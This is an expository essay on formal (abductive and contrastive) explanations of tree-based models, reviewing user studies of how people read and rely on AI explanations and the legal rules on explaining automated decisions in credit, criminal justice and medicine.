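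"Even if" explanations, or semi-factuals, describe a change that would not alter the outcome. An abductive explanation contains many of these. The explanation "high debt" implies that the bank would refuse A even with a good income, a home, or both. Aryal and Keane (2026), in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, compared a plain version, such as "Even if you asked for $65,000, you would be successful", with one that added a reason, such as a fair credit score. In 32 loan scenarios, 15 participants judged which version was more useful to the customer. They chose the one with a reason 69% of the time for approvals and 80% for refusals.

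The result suggests that A would prefer "Even with a good income, we would refuse you because of your high debt" to a bare statement that income wouldn't help. It doesn't show that A would understand the sentence better, because participants only stated a preference. Aryal and Keane also cite psychological research showing that "even if" statements weaken people's belief that the changed feature causes the outcome. A might therefore wrongly conclude that income is unimportant to the bank.

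### How people might misread an abductive explanation

One likely mistake is to take a sufficient reason for a necessary one, as A would by reading "high debt forces refusal" as "low debt brings approval". Darwiche and Ji call contrastive explanations "necessary reasons". A's contrastive explanation, "income and debt", corresponds to the fact that the forest refuses only people with a low income or high debt.

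Readers may also take "high debt" to be the cause of the refusal. People often use "cause" to mean something without which the outcome would have been different. A would have been refused even without high debt, because A had other sufficient reasons for refusal. The wording of an abductive explanation doesn't show whether there are others, so the rule Darwiche and Hirth propose for the word "because" could help prevent this mistake.

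The interviews suggest that people treat whichever features an explanation names as important. If the bank sent A only "low income and not a homeowner", A might decide that debt hardly mattered. A doctor could even take a reason for the model's prediction to be a cause of the patient's illness, as the asthma example showed.

The third danger is that people will treat the explanation as advice, as some interviewees did with SHAP scores. For a refused applicant, an abductive explanation only shows which changes won't help, so an applicant who reads it as a list of things to fix may be disappointed. An approved applicant can use it as a list of things to preserve. Suppose the forest approves someone because of "good income and low debt". As long as the bank keeps the same forest, that person can sell their home and still qualify, provided their income stays good and their debt stays low.

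Readers may be most likely to over-interpret short explanations. "High debt" is very easy to understand, and in the study of medical predictions people over-interpreted the easiest explanations most. Auditors and other trained readers might do better, since participants with more education in that study recognised somewhat more of the gaps, but none of these experiments tested professional auditors.

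The chatbot experiment suggests a remedy: state what the explanation leaves open, then supply the missing information. Formal methods suit this because they can compute both. The bank could send A this message, in which every sentence is provably true of the forest: "High debt alone is enough for us to refuse a loan. Paying it off would not be enough to get you one. You would also need either a good income or both long employment and a home."

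A may understand this letter better, but that is still a guess. It would be easy to test. Participants could read either the full letter or only its first sentence, then judge whether A would get the loan after paying off the debt. Readers of the short version should answer that they can't tell, and readers of the full version should answer no. If many readers of the short version answered yes, they would be making the predicted mistake even though a solver had proved the explanation correct.

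## Experiments on decisions: whether explanations help people judge when to rely on a model

A loan officer who knows why the forest refused applicant B still has to decide whether the refusal is a mistake. An explanation helps only if it makes the officer more likely to accept the forest's good decisions and overrule its bad ones. Researchers test this by showing people a model's predictions, some of them wrong, and recording which ones they follow.

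### Reliance and reported trust

People can follow a model when it is wrong or overrule it when it is right. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) calls these errors over-reliance and under-reliance. A single accuracy figure can hide which error people are making. Suppose the forest is right about 80 of every 100 applicants, and an officer reviews one batch of 100 without explanations and another with them.

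| | Follows the forest when it is right | Follows the forest when it is wrong | Officer's correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 60 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 70 |
| With explanations | 76 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 78 |

The explanations raise the officer's accuracy from 70% to 78%, but only by making the officer agree with the forest more often. The officer now catches 2 of the forest's 20 mistakes, down from 10, and would have been 80% accurate by following the forest every time.

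An experiment can't show whether explanations help people judge when to rely on a model if all the model's predictions are correct. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, as its authors acknowledge. Anything that made participants agree with the AI more often would therefore also have made them more accurate.

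Asking people how much they trust a system is a poor substitute for observing how they use it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI used its explanations more often, but their answers accounted for only about 7% of the variation in use. Distrust could even be useful, as it was for the participant who wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

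Two experiments published in 2021 showed that explanations can fail to help people judge when to rely on a model. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that seeing how a simple formula for apartment prices worked made people worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Inaccurate explanations can't have caused this second result, because people saw the formula itself.

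### Clinicians with good and biased models

In a randomised experiment published in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause of patients' acute respiratory failure. The participants read about the patients and looked at their chest X-rays. The University of Michigan describes the experiment in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

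Without AI, the participants' diagnoses were 73% accurate. They then judged six patients with the help of an AI's assessments. Three assessments came from a reasonably accurate model, and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used. The table shows the change in accuracy from the 73% baseline, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

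| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model lowered accuracy by about eleven points, and the heatmaps recovered only about two of them, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have helped a little or not at all. The experiment resembles Jacovi and colleagues' proposed test of secretly making a model worse. Switching to the biased model lowered accuracy by 14.2 points without heatmaps and by 13.5 with them.

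The heatmaps did show the bias. For the model that relied on age, they highlighted bones, which lose density as people get older, instead of the lungs. Jabbour points out that an explanation can help only if the clinician understands it, and a clinician may not realize that a highlighted collarbone relates to the patient's age.

An abductive explanation could be much more explicit. If a tree-based model predicted pneumonia from patient records in the same biased way, the explanation might be "aged 80 or over", with a proof that nothing else about the patient could change the prediction. Clinicians might well object to that more often than to a heatmap, but nobody appears to have tested this. The experiment does show that a visible clue to a model's bad reasoning isn't always enough to make clinicians object.

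*Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017) provides the closest medical evidence for tree-based models. The researchers trained Prescience, a system that uses boosted trees, on data from about 53,000 operations at two hospitals to predict hypoxaemia, a dangerous fall in blood oxygen. A chart beside each prediction shows which features raised or lowered the risk, such as a high body mass index or shallow breathing.

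Five anaesthesiologists watched replays of recorded operations. They estimated the risk of hypoxaemia before surgery in 198 cases and the risk over the next five minutes at 523 points during surgery. Each had the system's help with about half of the cases. The table shows the probability that a case in which hypoxaemia followed received a higher risk estimate than one in which it didn't. Guessing would score 0.50.

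| | Doctors alone | Doctors with Prescience | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before surgery | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The doctors improved a great deal, but the experiment can't show whether the explanations helped, because the doctors always saw the prediction and the chart together. They could have improved as much just by moving their estimates towards the system's. Lundberg and colleagues note that when doctors departed from the system's estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right. Like the loan officer in the example, the doctors did better with the model than without it but worse than the model on its own.

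An experiment with 35 neurosurgeons separated the effect of a model's predictions from the effect of its explanations. The neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with its predictions, and finally with heatmaps as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions and to 88.5% with the heatmaps, but the second increase was not statistically significant. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review that includes this experiment, also describes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated heatmaps highly for understandability and trust. The review rated only eight of the studies it covered, or 16%, as having a low risk of bias.

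High ratings don't show that explanations improve performance, and the evidence that they do is mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reviewed 13 studies that compared clinicians' performance with and without explanations of an AI's advice. Explanations improved performance in five studies, had no effect in six and made it worse in two. This count weights small and large studies equally, so it doesn't measure the average effect. The review also found that explanations sometimes lowered trust when the AI's advice was wrong, as good explanations should.

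Some studies have found that explanations help people judge when to rely on a model. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes an experiment in which clinicians received both correct and incorrect recommendations. Those who saw explanations were better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. The review also found that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence in 11 of 57 studies, though three of those 11 also reported some over-reliance or similar bias.

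There is still little evidence from patient care. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026) reports that SHAP has become the dominant explanation method and lists the lack of evidence from prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time, among the field's critical gaps. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined 82 studies with users and likewise states that the value of explanation methods has yet to be proved in practice.

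### Loans and house prices

In the loan experiment by Cau and Spano, 288 people with little experience of lending decided whether to approve applications. They practised on eight applications with feedback, then judged eight more without it. One group saw only the application. The others also saw the prediction of a random forest with 100 trees, its confidence and its general accuracy of 83%. Four of these groups also received an explanation, which was either SHAP scores, an Anchors rule, three similar applications or three counterfactuals.

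No type of explanation significantly improved accuracy at the threshold the researchers had set in advance (p < 0.01). Counterfactuals came closest (p = 0.015), followed by SHAP (p = 0.035).

The forest was wrong about three of the last eight applications. The table shows how many participants agreed with each of its predictions, with all types of explanation combined.

| Forest's prediction | Forest's confidence | Participants who agreed |
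|---|---|---|
| Right | high | 90% and 85% |
| Right | low | 71%, 56% and 44% |
| Wrong | high | 85% and 73% |
| Wrong | low | 72% |

On average, participants agreed with the forest's wrong predictions more often (77%) than with its right ones (69%). They made the correct decision 52% of the time, but would have been correct 62.5% of the time if they had always followed the forest.

The forest's stated confidence probably misled participants. High confidence more than tripled the odds that a participant would agree with the forest. Yet among these eight applications, the forest was right in only two of the four high-confidence cases and in three of the four low-confidence ones. The researchers had deliberately included many errors, so participants would probably do better with the forest's usual mix of predictions. Some may also have agreed with a wrong prediction because they had made the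 same mistake.

A further analysis treated right and wrong predictions separately. Cau and Spano conclude from it that counterfactuals improve decisions overall but can confuse people when the AI is right. If the analysis used the standard coding, the coefficients suggest a simpler reading: counterfactuals multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about 2.4 when the forest was wrong and made almost no difference when it was right. A useful explanation should have this effect. But the result rests on three wrong predictions, and the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance.

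If this result holds up, it is encouraging for contrastive explanations, which also show what could change a decision. Abductive explanations are closer to the Anchors rules, which did not significantly improve accuracy. Those rules allowed exceptions, and a rule without exceptions might be more useful, though it would usually be longer.

The house-price experiment by Röber and colleagues measured trust by people's choices, because critics consider trust questionnaires unreliable and open to bias. In the final round, participants chose for each house whether to use the AI's estimate or their own. Those who had seen counterfactuals with ranges chose the AI's estimate significantly more often than those who had seen no explanation. Single-value counterfactuals and feature scores had no significant effect.

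People generally made larger errors when they relied on themselves, so choosing the AI was usually sensible. However, the result doesn't show that ranges helped people recognise the houses on which the AI was wrong. For half of the houses, the researchers hid three of the ten features. Most participants in every group chose the AI for these houses, and the explanations made no significant difference.

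### When an explanation can reveal a mistake

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, offer a theory of why results vary so much. They distinguish three things that a person might understand about a case:

- the correct answer, such as whether B would repay the loan
- the model's answer, such as the forest's refusal
- the model's error, meaning whether those two answers differ

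Explanation programs generally work from the model alone. Chen and colleagues prove that people can learn how the model decides from such an explanation. But once people have seen the prediction, they can't learn any more from the explanation about the correct answer or the model's errors unless they know something about the task.

They illustrate this with an alien who knows no human language and has to sort texts by topic. An explanation that highlights "basketball" can show the alien that the model connects this string of letters with sport. The alien cannot tell whether the connection makes sense, so the best it can do is follow the model.

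A person who knows something about the task can use the explanation to check whether the model relied on a relevant feature and whether that feature affected the prediction in a plausible direction. For example, a loan officer might know that home ownership has been a poor guide to repayment in a city where most people rent. If the officer learns that B's refusal depended on home ownership, they have a reason to suspect a mistake.

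Explanations may have helped in this way in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, a study on radiology reports. On tasks where both the AI and people working without it were wrong, people's judgements shifted to the right answer when they saw the explanation of the AI's wrong prediction.

To test the role of prior knowledge, Chen and colleagues asked 242 people to judge from age and education whether someone earned more than $50,000. One group saw the two features labelled only "A" and "B". This group agreed with the AI 71% of the time, compared with 54% for those who saw the real names. People who can't judge a prediction for themselves therefore tend to accept it.

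The researchers then looked at 70 participants who believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. When the AI's prediction matched these beliefs, 91% agreed with it if the explanation highlighted education and 84% if it highlighted age. The predictions were the same, so the explanation caused the difference. When the prediction contradicted their beliefs, agreement fell to about 25%, whichever feature the explanation highlighted. The predictions and explanations were artificial, so the experiment measured agreement, not whether people caught real mistakes.

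People still need prior knowledge when an explanation is proved faithful, because formal methods also use only the model. Chen and colleagues write that "faithfulness to g alone is insufficient", where g is the model. An officer who knows nothing about lending learns no more about B's chances of repaying from a proved explanation than from the refusal itself.

For an officer who does know about lending, faithfulness matters a great deal. Suppose a heuristic program explains B's refusal by "low income" alone, and the officer finds this reasonable and approves the refusal. The abductive explanation, "low income and not a homeowner", would have shown the officer that the forest also used home ownership, which deserved a challenge. An unfaithful explanation can also lead the officer to overrule a good decision because of a bad reason that the forest never used.

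The theory also leaves out information a model can give about how certain its decision is, such as a forest's vote. The forest refused A by three votes to none but B by only two to one. If close votes are wrong more often, even someone who knows nothing about lending can tell from the vote that B's refusal is less certain. Ordinary abductive explanations don't include the vote. The extended version for boosted trees includes a guaranteed minimum confidence, but the loan experiment shows that confidence figures can do harm if they don't match how often the model is right.

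### Adding the model's past mistakes to a proof

Chen and colleagues suggest including information about a model's errors in its explanations. For instance, a program could report that the model is 90% accurate when a certain word is important to its prediction.

Abductive explanations are well suited to this because the model gives the same prediction to everyone they cover. Suppose the bank once lent to 200 people who had a low income and didn't own a home, and 150 of them repaid. The forest would have refused all 200, so it would have been wrong about three-quarters of them. The bank could add this figure to B's explanation, which would give the officer a good reason to overrule the forest. If a rule had exceptions, the forest would approve some people in the group, so the group's repayment rate wouldn't directly give the forest's error rate.

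This would be hard in practice. Once the bank follows the forest's decisions, it refuses everyone in the group and never learns who would have repaid. The figures therefore have to come from earlier loans or from a trial in which the bank approves some of these applicants anyway. In hospitals, treatment can distort the records, as it did for the pneumonia patients with asthma. An explanation that lists 20 exact measurements may also not match any past patient, though using ranges would help.

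No published experiment appears to have given decision makers formally computed explanations and counted how many of the model's mistakes they caught. Such an experiment should also test whether labelling an explanation "proved" makes people more likely to agree with the model. High confidence made participants in the loan experiment much more likely to agree with the forest, and the label might have the same effect. Researchers could show two groups the same explanations of both right and wrong predictions, with the label for only one group. If the label increased agreement with wrong predictions as much as with right ones, it would raise felt trust but not warranted trust.

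### Validation instead of explanation

Some medical researchers think this effort is misdirected. In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued that hospitals should not count on current explanation methods to justify decisions about individual patients. They recommended thoroughly testing a model's accuracy on patients from its own hospital and from others. They call this "a more direct means of achieving the goals often associated with explainability", in a passage quoted in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*.

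Doctors already prescribe some drugs, such as paracetamol, because trials show that they work, although scientists still don't fully understand how. In *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, the European Society for Organ Transplantation similarly expects the most convincing basis for trust to be real-world evaluations that show better outcomes or decisions than current practice.

The experiments support much of this argument. Jabbour's participants could not reliably spot a biased model from its explanations, but testing the model on enough patients of different ages would have revealed that it overdiagnosed pneumonia in people over 80. Measuring Prescience's accuracy showed that the anaesthesiologists would have done better to follow its estimates than to adjust them.

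Ghassemi and colleagues criticised methods that can misdescribe how a model reached a particular prediction, which an abductive explanation of a tree-based model can't do. But they also worried about how people interpret explanations, and a proof doesn't help with that.

Validation can also miss faults when the records used for testing share them. The pneumonia model would have passed a test at any hospital that treated asthma patients the same way, and people found the fault by reading its rules. Developers are better placed to use explanations than a busy clinician because they can study many of them, alongside the correct answers, before anyone uses the model. They can then use validation to measure how much harm a suspicious rule does.

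Validation also serves some people better than others. According to Chen and colleagues, doctors, judges and loan officers mainly want the correct answer, as patients largely do, but loan applicants and defendants may care more about how the model decided and where it went wrong, so that they can appeal. B can learn from a proved explanation whether home ownership decided the case, even if that explanation would not have helped the loan officer make a better decision. A report that the forest is right about 80% of applicants does not contain this information.

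## Laws, rulings and deployed systems in finance, justice and medicine

Where B lives determines whether a bank has to tell B that home ownership decided the case. In the European Union, people have a right to an explanation so that they can contest automated decisions. American lenders must give refused applicants a short list of reasons. Defendants and patients often have weaker rights, or none.

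### A refused phone contract in Vienna

The leading European ruling concerns a woman, known in the proceedings as CK, whom a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet sent CK a score and told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court that later handled the case, the score showed very good credit standing, the opposite of the assessment behind the refusal.

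The Vienna court asked an expert what information CK would need, and the expert listed CK's own data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data are assigned the same value. To let CK check this information, the company would also have to supply a list of scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers.

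In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, recognised "a genuine right to an explanation". Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step satisfies that right, because neither is concise and intelligible. However complicated its model, the company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used. The judges suggested that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far a change in the applicant's data would have led to a different result.

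The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that a score can itself count as such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

Suppose applicant A lives in Vienna and the loan forest refuses applications automatically. The explanation "high debt forces refusal" is short and true, and it states a principle that the forest applies to everyone. It probably isn't enough by itself, because A can't tell from it that the bank also used income, employment and home ownership. The bank could easily add that list.

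It is harder to say whether A could contest the decision, which is the main purpose of the right. Suppose the bank's records wrongly show high debt. A could prove the mistake and still be refused for having a low income and no home. A's contrastive explanations show that correcting debt and income together could change the result, as could correcting debt, employment and home ownership together. The abductive explanation shows that if the debt figure is right, no correction to the other three features can change the result.

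A contrastive explanation comes closest to the judges' example, though they referred to the "extent" of the change. For yes/no features, naming the feature is enough. If the bank records income in euros, naming "income and debt" doesn't show the size of the change, so the bank would have to add ranges or a specific alternative.

An unfaithful explanation fails the standard set by the words "actually applied", though the judges didn't ask for a proof or prescribe a method. If the bank tells B that "low income" led to the refusal, but the forest approves B's homeowning neighbour with the same low income, the bank has described a principle that the forest does not apply. B could cite the neighbour's approval as evidence. If the bank had instead computed an abductive explanation of the right model, no such counterexample would exist.

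CK's case shows why that proviso matters. Even a correct proof about the "equal weighting" formula would have been useless to her if that formula had not produced the refusal. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the company had to explain any difference between the two results.

### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrecy exempted it from disclosing more. Austrian law supported this argument because it generally denied people access to their data when that would reveal a business secret. The judges ruled that EU law doesn't allow such a general exclusion. A company that wants to withhold information must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see.

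Formal explanations can worsen this conflict because they contain exact rules of the model. A's three abductive explanations together cover all eleven kinds of applicant that the loan forest refuses, so a letter containing all three would disclose every decision the forest can make. A is an extreme case, with the unfavourable value for every feature. B's only abductive explanation covers four of the eleven refusals. SHAP scores also reveal something about a model, but they don't provide rules that a competitor could copy directly.

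A bank in this position could submit all three explanations to the authority and argue that A should receive less. The ruling gives the authority the information it needs to weigh that argument, and perhaps the access that outside auditors usually lack. If it had the forest, the authority could also check whether the three explanations are true, but it would still have to establish that the bank had used that forest.

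### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American lenders have a more modest duty under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a law against discrimination. Regulation B, which implements the act, entitles refused applicants to the specific principal reasons for the refusal, whether a person or a program made the decision. Under the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the regulation (*Comment for 1002.9*, as it stood in August 2026), the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not omit any factor that was a principal reason.

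The notice need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can list "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

An abductive explanation meets the requirement of accuracy. Because it is minimal, it can't cite a factor that the forest ignores.

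Completeness is harder to establish, because "principal" has no definition in logic. A's high debt was enough for refusal, but paying it off would not have been enough for approval, so a bank that cites only debt might have left out a principal reason. B's case is simpler because the only abductive explanation consists of income and home ownership, and the bank should name both.

The commentary describes two acceptable ways for a lender to choose reasons from a credit scoring system. Both select the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below an average. The first uses the average for applicants who barely passed, and the second uses the average for all applicants. Both methods suit a scorecard, which awards points factor by factor. On a scorecard, the differences from the average in the second method are exactly the applicant's SHAP scores, if the SHAP program compares the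 applicant with the same group. This may be one reason SHAP appealed to lenders that had moved from scorecards to boosted trees.

The loan forest does not use points, but a lender could adapt the idea by comparing the features directly. Five of the sixteen kinds of applicant get a loan, three of them by only two votes to one. The table assumes that all kinds of applicant are equally common.

| Favourable value | Applicant A | Applicants who just passed | All applicants | A's exact SHAP score |
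|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low debt | no | 3 of 3 | half | −0.15 |
| Good income | no | 2 of 3 | half | −0.11 |
| Owns a home | no | 2 of 3 | half | −0.03 |
| Long employment | no | 1 of 3 | half | −0.03 |

Compared with applicants who just passed, A is furthest behind on debt, then equally far behind on income and home ownership. Compared with all applicants, A is equally far behind on all four factors. SHAP ranks debt and income well above the other two. A lender that wanted to avoid mentioning home ownership could therefore choose SHAP. The commentary allows other methods if their results are "substantially similar" to those of either accepted method, but it doesn't define how similar they must be.

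The bank could name all four factors, since each appears in at least one of A's abductive explanations. That list would be accurate and within the length the commentary advises. But A would not learn from it that high debt rules out a loan, or that low debt and a good income would be enough to get one. Regulation B does not require the bank to disclose either fact, so a contrastive explanation would go beyond what the law requires.

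Abductive explanations fit the commentary's rule on automatic refusals particularly well. If a lender's system automatically refuses anyone with a certain negative factor, such as a bankruptcy, the lender must disclose that factor. High debt has the same effect in the loan forest, although nobody wrote such a rule. A solver can find every such factor by testing whether each of an applicant's feature values forces refusal by itself. The commentary does not address automatic refusals that a model has learned from data, but a bank that knew of one would have a strong reason to disclose it.

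A proof about the forest may also concern the wrong part of the process. If an application passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses it, the reasons must come from the officer's review. If the score is borderline and the officer makes the final decision, the reasons must come from both stages. Many lenders also buy credit scores from outside companies. A solver might prove that a score below 620 forces refusal, but it can't analyse how the score was calculated without the outside company's model. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender to disclose up to four key factors behind a credit score it used, or five if the number of recent credit enquiries is one of them. The lender must still give its own reasons for refusal.

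The CFPB gave more explicit guidance on complex models in two circulars, which it withdrew on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. In the first, a 2022 circular on credit decisions made with complex algorithms, the agency took the position that a lender can't justify breaking the rules by saying its technology is too complicated to understand, as the law firm Krieg DeVault summarises it. In the second, from 2023, the agency warned lenders against ticking reasons on its sample forms if those reasons did not specifically and accurately describe why they had refused the applicant.

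The withdrawal did not change Regulation B or the commentary, which still require lenders to give accurate reasons whatever credit scoring system they use. A lender that scores applicants with hundreds of boosted trees therefore has the same duty as before, but less official guidance on how to meet it.

### A secret risk score at sentencing

Criminal courts have been more willing to accept secrecy. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin considered the sentence of Eric Loomis, who denied taking part in a drive-by shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The sentencing judge imposed six years in prison after referring to a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that rated Loomis as a high risk for reoffending. The program's maker, Northpointe, treated its method as a trade secret. Researchers often test explanation programs on the compas dataset,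 which contains records of Florida defendants scored by the same product.

Loomis argued that nobody can challenge the accuracy of a score without knowing how the program calculates it. The court upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could check the information that went into the score, which came from his own answers and public criminal records. But it barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required the reports they receive to warn them about the tool's weaknesses, including its secrecy and doubts about its treatment of minorities.

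As far as is publicly known, COMPAS used weighted formulas rather than trees, but logical methods can also explain such formulas. Loomis might have learned from an abductive explanation that a young age at first arrest and a certain number of earlier offences were enough for a high rating. That would have made the right to check the inputs more useful, because a mistake in either entry could have changed the rating, but if both were correct, no other mistake could have.

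Loomis objected to the use of gender in COMPAS, and the parties disagreed about how the program took it into account. Anyone with the program could have settled that factual dispute by testing whether Loomis would have received the same rating as a woman. But the court accepted that considering gender could make the score more accurate, so the main disagreement was about whether that justified using it. Proof that gender had changed the rating would not have resolved that disagreement.

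Several other objections would have remained. Wisconsin had not yet finished studying how well the tool worked on the state's population. The scores described groups of similar offenders, while a sentence punishes one person. The trial judge also said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. This amounts to claiming other sufficient reasons, as the bank has for refusing A, but a solver that can check such a claim about a forest cannot check it about a judge.

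### Durham's random forest

Police in Durham, England, used the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) to help decide what should happen to people after arrest. Researchers at the University of Cambridge built it with the force. HART was a random forest of 509 trees, trained on about 104,000 custody records from 2008 to 2012. Of its 34 features, 29 concerned the suspect's past dealings with the police. The others included age, gender and two based on postcode.

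HART's forest predicted whether a suspect would commit a serious offence in the next two years (high risk), only a less serious one (moderate risk) or none (low risk). The moderate group was eligible for Checkpoint, a rehabilitation programme that let people avoid prosecution if they completed it. HART only advised the custody officer, who made the decision. Suspects therefore couldn't use the special safeguards in UK data protection law to obtain an explanation of their rating, because those safeguards applied only to decisions taken solely by computer.

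Durham started using HART around 2017. Figures obtained by the campaign group Fair Trials show about 22,000 assessments of some 12,000 people. In tests on later records, the forest assigned the correct one of the three categories about 63% of the time. Its designers counted underestimating someone's risk as a worse error than overestimating it.

Most public criticism concerned the postcodes. If police patrol poor areas more heavily, they make more arrests there, and a model trained on those arrests may rate their residents as riskier. In 2018, the campaign group Big Brother Watch reported that one feature came from a commercial product that sorts households into types such as "Disconnected Youth" and "Asian Heritage". Durham removed that feature from a later version. The force stopped using HART in 2020, citing the resources needed to keep it up to date and properly supervised.

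A formal explanation could have addressed the postcode criticism in individual cases. Darwiche and Hirth's test for bias, with the postcode features marked as protected, would have shown whether a different address could have changed a suspect's rating. If so, the suspect's lawyer could have raised that specific objection with the officer. Showing that postcodes never affected any suspect's rating would have required a search over the whole model.

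The ordinary definition of a contrastive explanation accepts any change of category, but someone rated high risk needed a moderate rating, not a low one, to get a place on Checkpoint. The program computing the explanations would therefore have had to treat "high" and "low" as a single result, "not eligible", and look for changes that led to "moderate". Even then, a suspect could hardly have used the explanation as advice, since nobody can change their criminal record or their age. It would mainly have helped to identify which errors in the police records were worth correcting.

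Current programs probably could not have computed these explanations. HART's forest had 509 trees, about five times as many as the forests Izza and colleagues tested. Its trees were probably also too deep for that method, because HART was trained on so many records.

A proof could not have settled the most serious disputes, including whether a forest that was wrong more than a third of the time should influence prosecutions and whether the designers were right to prefer overestimates. The forest was also trained on Durham's own records, so offences recorded only by another force did not count. A suspect could therefore have received a provably correct explanation of a rating based on an incomplete history.

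### Software for clinicians

Under American law, whether medical software needs regulatory review can depend on whether it explains its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some programs that support clinicians' decisions. To qualify, a program must enable clinicians to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the program when they diagnose or treat a patient.

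The exemption gives neither the doctor nor the patient a right to an explanation. A manufacturer may sell a program that nobody can explain, but must then follow the rules for medical devices. Programs that analyse medical images or patterns in signals from monitoring equipment don't qualify for the exemption, however well their output is explained. An X-ray model is therefore still a device, and a system like Prescience, which uses live data from the operating theatre, probably would be too.

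The exemption matters more for tree-based models that use ordinary patient records. In the earlier pneumonia example, a doctor could review the explanation "has asthma and is under 50" and reject the low-risk prediction. But the FDA's guidance on the exemption, revised in January 2026, recommends that manufacturers also describe in plain language how the program works, which data they used to develop it and how it performed in clinical studies. An abductive explanation contains no information about data or performance, which a doctor would need if the fault were less obvious than the one about asthma.

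Abductive explanations could help with another of the FDA's concerns, that clinicians should know when patient information is missing. Suppose a patient's kidney test has not come back. If the program finds an abductive explanation that doesn't include the test, the prediction will be the same whatever the result. If every abductive explanation includes the test, the result could change the prediction. A feature score calculated with a guessed test result can't guarantee either conclusion.

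The length of an explanation and the urgency of a decision limit what a doctor can review. An oncologist planning treatment might have time to go through an explanation with 20 measurements, but an emergency doctor probably would not. The guidance also treats urgency as an obstacle to independent review.

The exemption lets a product avoid FDA review on the assumption that clinicians can judge its recommendations for themselves. But the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment often followed a biased model even when they could see what it had used. A manufacturer could add formal explanations to qualify for the exemption, and patients would then lose the official check on whether the model works.

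### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies across several sectors. According to *Article 86* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, people can ask for an explanation when an organisation bases a decision about them on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

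The right covers systems listed in Annex III of the act, including those used to assess creditworthiness, in law enforcement and in the courts. Most diagnostic software falls under a different part of the act, so patients generally don't have this right, although the annex does include emergency triage systems.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. If the loan forest refuses A automatically, A would rely on the GDPR. If a loan officer makes the decision after looking at the forest's output, the GDPR's right may not apply, and Article 86 is meant to cover that case. A formal explanation could then show what forced the forest to recommend refusal, but the bank would also have to explain how much weight the officer gave to that recommendation and what else the officer considered.

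The European consumer organisation BEUC wants the right to explanation to go further. In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), it argues that an explanation should enable people to recognise a breach of the law and complain to the authorities. Breaches might include biased training data, poor validation or a lack of effective human oversight. A proof about a model can show that a decision depended on gender or a postcode, which would at least give someone grounds to ask about the data, but it doesn't reveal any of these breaches directly.

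BEUC also argues that the Vienna ruling should guide the interpretation of Article 86, because both concern a right to an explanation and use the word "meaningful". If courts agree, a statement of what would have changed the result could also satisfy part of the new duty. Article 86 doesn't mention proofs or require a particular method of explanation, so a bank could try to comply with SHAP scores or a plain written account.

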